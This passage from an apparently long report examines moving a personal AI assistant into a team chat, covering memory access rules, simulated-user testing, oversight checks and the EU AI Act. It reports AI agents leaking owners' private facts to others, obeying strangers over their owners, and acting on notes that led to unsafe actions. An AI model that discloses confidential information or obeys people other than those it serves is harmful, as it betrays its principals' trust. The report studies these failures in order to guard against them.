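The chats also exposed a problem that tests with scripted users tend to miss. Friends couldn't tell whether a message from Liv reflected something Borges had just asked for, a standing instruction, or the agent's own initiative. If the manager's assistant declines an invitation in the team chat, her colleagues may reasonably assume that she decided to. The agent also collected information from the friends. When one of them posted a photo of her baby, it went to a system that only Borges controlled. She had agreed to Liv's presence in the chat, but nobody had explained what the agent might store. Each such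 message adds to the facts that the agent has to keep from the wrong people.

The evidence comes from one agent and one circle of friends. Borges built the agent, chose and coded the examples alone, and sells a product based on it. Twelve friends also answered questions, but people who disliked Liv may have been less willing to take part. The lunch reply shows that such a disclosure can happen without an attacker, but not how often it does.

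### How much to put down to the tuning

Whether the trouble comes from personalization or from having several people present depends on the kind of failure. Untuned models also struggle to arrange a meeting among several people, and they find it much easier when there is a single organiser. If the manager's assistant mishandles a nine-person meeting, the number of people is the most likely cause. Tuning might make this worse or better, but none of these studies tested a tuned and an untuned agent on the same meeting.

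Leaks are different because they need both ingredients. MuPPET has no condition without memories, but for this failure we can fill in the missing scores, since an agent that has never received a private fact can't reveal it except by a lucky guess. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the difference in differences is then

(23.5 − 9.9) − (0 − 0) = 13.6 points,

where a positive number is bad because it counts leaks. This doesn't mean that tuning accounts for 13.6 points and the group for the rest. Taking away the memories would prevent all 23.5 points of leaks in the group, and taking away the group would prevent 13.6 of them. Both can be true because the two causes multiply instead of adding up, and there is no correct way to divide the total between them.

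The failure most fairly blamed on the agent's memory is using one person's login or preferences for another. It happens even with a single newcomer and no group. Even then, the problem is less that the agent remembers information about a person than that it loses track of which person the information belongs to.

Of these problems, obedience to strangers is probably the one least caused by tuning. The agents in the two-week trial had owners, profiles and memory files, but these did too little to make them favour their owners. Tuning them better to their owners might have helped.

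An untuned copy of the manager's assistant would therefore probably have the same trouble with meetings and with colleagues who give conflicting orders. It would not reveal her plans for the supplier unless it could read her email. None of these studies separates the private facts an agent can reach from the habits it has formed by serving someone, because "memory" covers both. Separating them would require a third assistant in the team chat, with access to the manager's files but no history of working for her. If it leaked as much as the tuned one, the cause would be access to her information rather than months of learning her preferences.

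## What this means for overseeing an agent that is moved

Before the manager's assistant joins the team chat, someone has to decide what it may bring with it and what it may do there. This overseer may be the manager herself in a small firm, or the IT department in a larger one. They will probably have some evidence, such as the developer's benchmark scores, a trial with simulated users, or the manager's months of satisfied use. All of it comes from other settings, so the overseer needs to know how far it applies to the team chat.

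### Whether old test results still hold

Developers usually test a model by sending it one question at a time, with no memory of any user. In *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) compared such tests with the answers real people get. They had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste 13 prompts into their own accounts, then sent the same prompts to the same two models without any user history. When a prompt asked for company recommendations, the models without history named Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91%. In the users' accounts, the figures were 35% and 37%.

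Personal history may not explain the whole difference, because a chat product can add its own instructions and search results. In another test, which avoids this problem, the researchers gave the models the histories or profiles of ten simulated users and asked 514 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge exam. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower with these additions than in any run without them. On a quarter of the questions, a history led to at least one answer that hadn't appeared in ten runs without a history. The scores varied by a few percentage points, about the gap between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard.

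These models are old, and Wang and colleagues never moved an account to a new person. Every account came with its own history, so they changed the tuning and the user together. But their results suggest that a benchmark score describes the untuned agent. In the four-score comparison, it can help fill in the untuned agent's row but provides little information about the tuned agent in either setting.

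Simulated users are the cheapest way to get the missing scores. Two studies compared them with people on τ-bench, a set of customer service tasks such as returning an order. Both changed only who played the customer, and neither used a personalized agent.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested an agent running on GPT-4o. When they replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated customer, the agent's success rate rose from 67.0% to 75.9%. They then chose 18 tasks of evenly spread difficulty, on which the agent had averaged 50% with a simulated customer, and gave them to people. With participants in the United States it succeeded 45.2% of the time, which looks like a close match. To see whether the match held for easy and hard tasks separately, they calculated

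Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|,

where hᵢ is the success rate with humans at difficulty level i, sᵢ is the rate with simulated users, and wᵢ is the share of attempts at that level. The result was 15.1 percentage points. On tasks the agent had never completed with the simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8% of people, and on tasks it had completed 60% of the time, it succeeded with only 39.0%.

Some of the gap on the hardest tasks may come from measuring difficulty with only five runs per task. An agent that completes a task 15% of the time will fail all five runs 44% of the time. The small number of runs can't explain why results differed between groups of people. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of attempts with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of attempts with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. A trial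 with one of the manager's colleagues may therefore be a poor guide to how well the assistant will work for another.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 user simulators. A GPT-5.2 agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. People's messages were short 29.0% of the time, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o's. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. When GPT-5 mini was given a description of how people behave, some of its habits became more human, but its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

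The benchmark's automatic grading was another problem. Of the conversations it marked as failures, people judged 70.6% successful. They judged 33% of those it marked as passes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The people weren't always right either, because a customer can't see whether the agent changed the correct record. An overseer should therefore check the calendar as well as ask the colleague whether the meeting got booked.

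A simulator's bias would cancel out in the difference in differences if it inflated the scores of the tuned and untuned agents equally. Suh and colleagues' experiment suggests that this isn't safe to assume, because one assistant's 20-point lead with its simulated user disappeared with people.

### What to do with the memory

The overseer can let the assistant bring all its memories into the team chat, bring none, or use each memory only among people who were present when the assistant recorded it.

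*GateMem* (2026) gives some idea of what an assistant gains and risks by using everything it remembers. The researchers wrote 91 long histories set in hospitals, offices, schools and households, with an average of about 13 people sharing each assistant. They asked 2,218 questions, some of them from people who weren't entitled to an answer. The table shows results for GPT-5.4. A violation means the assistant revealed protected information, or didn't refuse or redact when it should have.

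| What the assistant could draw on | Office: proper requests served | Office: violations | Medical: proper requests served | Medical: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 89.6% | 33.9% | 91.4% | 10.4% |
| Retrieved entries | 74.0% | 29.8% | 64.8% | 25.0% |
| Retrieved entries with access rules | 76.0% | 19.9% | 37.1% | 10.9% |

In the office, adding access rules to retrieval cut violations by a third without making the assistant less useful. In the medical setting, the same change cut violations by more than half, but the assistant served far fewer of the people it should have helped. Reading the whole history made the assistant most useful in both settings, but in the office it led to a violation in one of every three tests. With the whole history, GPT-4o-mini also used about 7,600 tokens (pieces of text) per office question, compared with about 1,800 with access rules, though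 it answered faster.

These assistants served a group from the start, so the figures show the harm from access rules but not the effect of moving a personal assistant. The manager's office is probably closer to the office tests, where access rules did little harm.

If the assistant brings no memories, it can't leak them, but it also loses everything useful it has learned. The manager's colleagues may not miss much of this, since it mostly concerns her, but she'll have to explain her preferences again whenever she uses the assistant in the chat.

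Leaving memories out of the chat is safer than deleting them, because the overseer can reverse it. Deletion can also be incomplete. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) explains that a deleted fact can survive in summaries, search indexes and copies. It describes a system called LinEra that also erases whatever the assistant derived from the deleted material. In one test, when the assistant had summarized whole sessions, deleting 1% of the messages erased 73.0% of its derived memories and lowered its score for answering questions about the past from 27.8 to 13.8. When it had summarized four messages at a time, the same deletion erased 3.8% and lowered its score from 31.8 to 30.7. An assistant that keeps short, separate notes should therefore lose less when asked to forget something.

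The remaining option is to keep the memories but limit where the assistant can use them. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes an exact rule for this. A memory m may enter a conversation only if

V ⊆ A(m),

where V is the set of people who can see the current conversation and A(m) is the set of people who were present when the assistant recorded m. In other words, everybody who is present now must have been present then. The software applies the rule before the model reads anything, so a persuasive colleague can't talk the model out of it. If the software can't tell who is present, it lets in only public information.

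The manager mentioned dropping the supplier when she was alone with the assistant, so that memory stays out of the team chat. If she discussed a budget with the assistant and the finance director, the assistant can use that memory whenever only she and the director are present. In 79 invented scenarios, no forbidden fact got through. Liu points out that this follows from the rule, so the test mainly shows that the software applies the rule correctly. The rule depends on the chat software correctly reporting who is in the conversation.

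The rule blocks many harmless uses of memory. Suppose the manager tells the finance director about the supplier in one conversation and the engineer in another. The assistant still can't mention it when all three are together, because neither conversation included all of them. When a new colleague joins the team, the assistant can no longer use any non-public memory from the team chat there, because the newcomer wasn't present for any of it. Unless the manager repeats her ten o'clock rule in the team chat, the assistant can't use it there and may book her for a nine o'clock call. If a summary combines several conversations, Liu's system withholds it from everyone but the owner because it can't check each fact separately.

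An audience limit doesn't prevent overreach when the owner is alone with the assistant, because she is allowed to see everything. If the manager starts using the assistant for contracts, the permission she gave it earlier to act without asking still applies. A limit on that permission has to specify the kind of task as well as the people. None of these limits works on tuning that is stored in the model's weights.

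### Checks outside the model

The overseer can tell the model who is allowed to do what, or have other software enforce those permissions. Yang and colleagues tested a version of each approach on models that had to handle conflicting requests from people of different rank. In one condition, they gave the model a verified list of everyone's role and authority, with a procedure for settling conflicts. In the other, a software gate passed on only the requests from the people with the highest authority. The table shows how accurately the models carried out the right requests before and after each change.

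| Model | Adding policy text | Adding the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.7% → 68.0% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.9% → 81.4% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.5% → 45.5% | 49.5% → 64.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 60.2% → 67.5% | 60.3% → 55.2% |

The policy text clearly helped Qwen3-30B and clearly hurt Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the other two changes could be due to chance. The gate helped GPT-4o-mini a great deal. Qwen3-30B's loss with the gate could also be due to chance, though Yang and colleagues suggest that removing requests can also remove context the model needs. The researchers told the gate whose requests counted, which a real gate would have to work out. None of the models was personalized, and the test measured obedience to the right people, not discretion.

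Because the effect of policy text is hard to predict, an overseer should test it with the specific model before relying on it. For private information, a check outside the model is more dependable. Lin and colleagues describe simulated tests in which one user's memories leaked to another through a shared store. Dividing the store by user, filtering entries by owner, and checking ownership after retrieval could each block the leak. Somebody then has to decide who may see or do what, and keep those rules up to date as people join, leave and change jobs. Instructions are still useful for matters that are hard to turn into rules, such as how much detail to give when the manager is away.

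The overseer can also restore confirmation steps that the manager had waived. For a trial period after the move, the software could require approval before the assistant declines an invitation, sends a message outside the team or spends money. The person whose calendar or budget is affected should give that approval. Like other hard limits, this requirement belongs in the software's settings rather than in a note.

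The trial also provides evidence about the assistant's error rate. If the assistant proposes five such actions each working day, it will make 100 proposals in four weeks. If all 100 are correct, its true error rate is probably below 3%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 300 proposals, all correct, or about 12 weeks. At 30 seconds each, checking 300 proposals takes two and a half hours.

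This works only if people read what they approve. If they notice only half of the errors, 300 approvals with no objection put the error rate below 2%, not 1%. The overseer could include a few deliberately wrong proposals, with the action disabled, and count how many of them people catch.

### How to re-test before a move

Confirmation steps catch wrong actions, but they are less suited to catching leaks, which can occur in any sentence the assistant writes. The overseer can test for leaks before the move, using invented secrets and accounts that can't send real messages. The tuned and untuned assistants should run on the same model version, with the same tools, tasks and grading.

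When the manager is alone with her assistant, there is nobody to leak her secrets to. For leaks, the old setting therefore has to be a conversation with one colleague, such as the assistant answering an email for her, and the new setting is the team chat. Suppose the overseer wants to detect a rise in leaks from 10% of conversations to 23%, roughly the change in MuPPET when Gemini 2.5 Pro's audience grew from one person to a group. The number of conversations needed in each setting is

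n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two leak rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.23, n is about 124. The overseer would then expect about 12 leaks with one colleague and 29 in the team chat.

The untuned assistant has no secrets to leak, so it is more useful to compare the tuned assistant with one that can open the manager's files but has never worked for her. If that assistant leaks 10% of the time in both settings, detecting a 13-point difference in differences takes about 207 conversations in each of the four arms.

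Differences in completed tasks are harder to detect. In the invented example with 100 scheduling tasks per arm, the difference in differences has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, so an overseer who measured −15 points couldn't rule out chance. Detecting a difference of 10 points would take nearly 600 tasks per arm if each arm had different tasks. Giving both assistants the same tasks makes the comparison more precise, and in favourable cases fewer than 150 would be enough.

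Each test conversation should run for about ten turns, because models that keep a secret at first often reveal it later. A 1% chance of a leak at each turn becomes a nearly 10% chance over ten turns, if the turns are independent. The overseer should count the conversations that contain any leak, because an average score can be high even when many conversations leak. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a final privacy score of 77.8 out of 100 but leaked information in 36.3% of its conversations. The overseer should also count the proper requests that the assistant refused.

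Rare but serious errors, such as paying the wrong supplier, can go unseen even in hundreds of trials. If an error has probability p, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so 300 trials without an error show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 1%, or one wrong payment in every hundred.

Thirty conversations of ten turns each don't count as 300 independent trials, because one misunderstanding can affect a whole conversation. The result applies only to the kinds of situation tested. Reading the assistant's notes can suggest situations to include, but it can't replace the test, since harmless-looking notes also led to unsafe actions in Liang and colleagues' experiments.

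Teams also change after the move. Lin and colleagues propose testing three versions of the same history, in which a colleague keeps access to some information, loses it, or loses and regains it. An assistant can fail by telling a former team member too much, or by still refusing someone whose access has returned. The overseer could run this test in the manager's team with an engineer who leaves the supplier project and later rejoins it.

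### Who keeps the record

To build the tuned and untuned versions, the overseer has to know how the agent was tuned. A useful record would contain the model version, the instructions, any adapter and the data behind it, and the source, date and audience of each memory. It should also list the permissions people have granted and the results of earlier tests.

The organization that deploys the assistant is best placed to keep this record. The assistant shouldn't hold the only copy, because it can rewrite its own notes. Nor should the manager, because she may leave, and someone else will need the record when she does. She should still be able to read and correct it, since she is the most likely to notice when a note leaves out the context of something she said.

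An employer usually can't see how a commercial product selects memories or when its model changes, so the developer has to supply that part of the record. Wang and colleagues want developers to explain how their products personalize answers and to give researchers anonymized or synthetic user profiles for testing.

The record would itself be sensitive, because it would show that the manager may drop the supplier. Lin and colleagues recommend giving the full record only to authorized auditors and a redacted version to people with less access. A record of where a memory came from doesn't need to keep content the manager has since deleted.

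### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has terms for changes of this kind, but it doesn't require a new assessment just because an AI system's users change. The Act's main assessment duties cover systems it classes as high-risk, and those duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the timetable in July 2026. According to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*, stand-alone systems must comply from 2 December 2027, and AI used as a safety component in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

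Once the duties apply, much will depend on whether a move counts as a "substantial modification". The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines this as a change after release that the provider didn't foresee or plan for in its initial assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose for which it was assessed. The definition doesn't mention users, so adding eight colleagues matters only if it has one of these effects.

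The intended purpose is the use the provider describes in its documents, including the context and conditions of use. Adding colleagues is a planned change if those documents describe an assistant for teams whose members come and go, but it is harder to fit within the description of a private assistant for one person.

For the manager's assistant, a new task is more likely to matter legally than new people. Scheduling calls for eight colleagues is unlikely to be high-risk. Ranking job applicants probably would be, even if the manager remained the only user, because the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment among the high-risk areas. Her employer could then take on the legal duties of a provider. *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, from datalawgy, explains that this can happen when an organization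 changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Restoring confirmation steps wouldn't avoid this, because human involvement doesn't remove high-risk status under the draft guidelines, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*.

The EU's AI Office may clarify some of this in its guidelines on substantial modification, which it was still developing according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a June 2026 report by the think tank CERRE. Other laws, including those on data protection, may also limit what the assistant can do with memories about people.

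### When a re-test costs too much

People may be unwilling to run hundreds of conversations each time an assistant changes hands, and reading them is a bigger burden than the computing. Two arms of 124 conversations with ten turns each would use about 19 million tokens, at the 7,600 tokens per answer that GPT-4o-mini used in *GateMem*'s office tests. That would cost about $95 at a hypothetical price of $5 per million tokens. Reading the conversations would take more than 20 hours at five minutes each.

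Software can do some of that reading. In *GateMem*, a language model's judgements about leaks and other failures closely matched those of human reviewers, and the overall rates differed by at most about one percentage point. Language models are less reliable at judging whether people liked the service. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 gave an agent's replies much higher ratings for human-likeness than the people who had talked to it did. It therefore makes sense to have a model look for leaks and to ask colleagues whether the assistant was useful.

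People don't need to repeat every test. Zhou and colleagues recommend running the full set with simulated users, then having people complete a smaller set that includes easy and hard tasks from each area. If the main conclusion changes when people do the tasks, the overseer shouldn't rely on the simulated result. Thirty conversations with colleagues are too few to measure a 1% error rate, but they may well be enough to show that half the team can't get the assistant to book a room.

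A company with hundreds of assistants can also share some tests across them. It can test the audience limit and the payment checks once for each software version, because these work the same way for every owner. It can test common moves, such as a handover to one colleague, on a sample of assistants with different histories. The assistants' notes and habits differ, so a good result for the sample doesn't guarantee that an untested assistant will be safe. A full test makes the most sense for assistants that can spend money or hold other people's secrets.

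For a single assistant that mostly books meetings, the objection is probably right. The overseer can instead move it without its private memories and require confirmation for a few weeks. The manager can then restore memories one at a time as the team needs them, starting with the ten o'clock rule.
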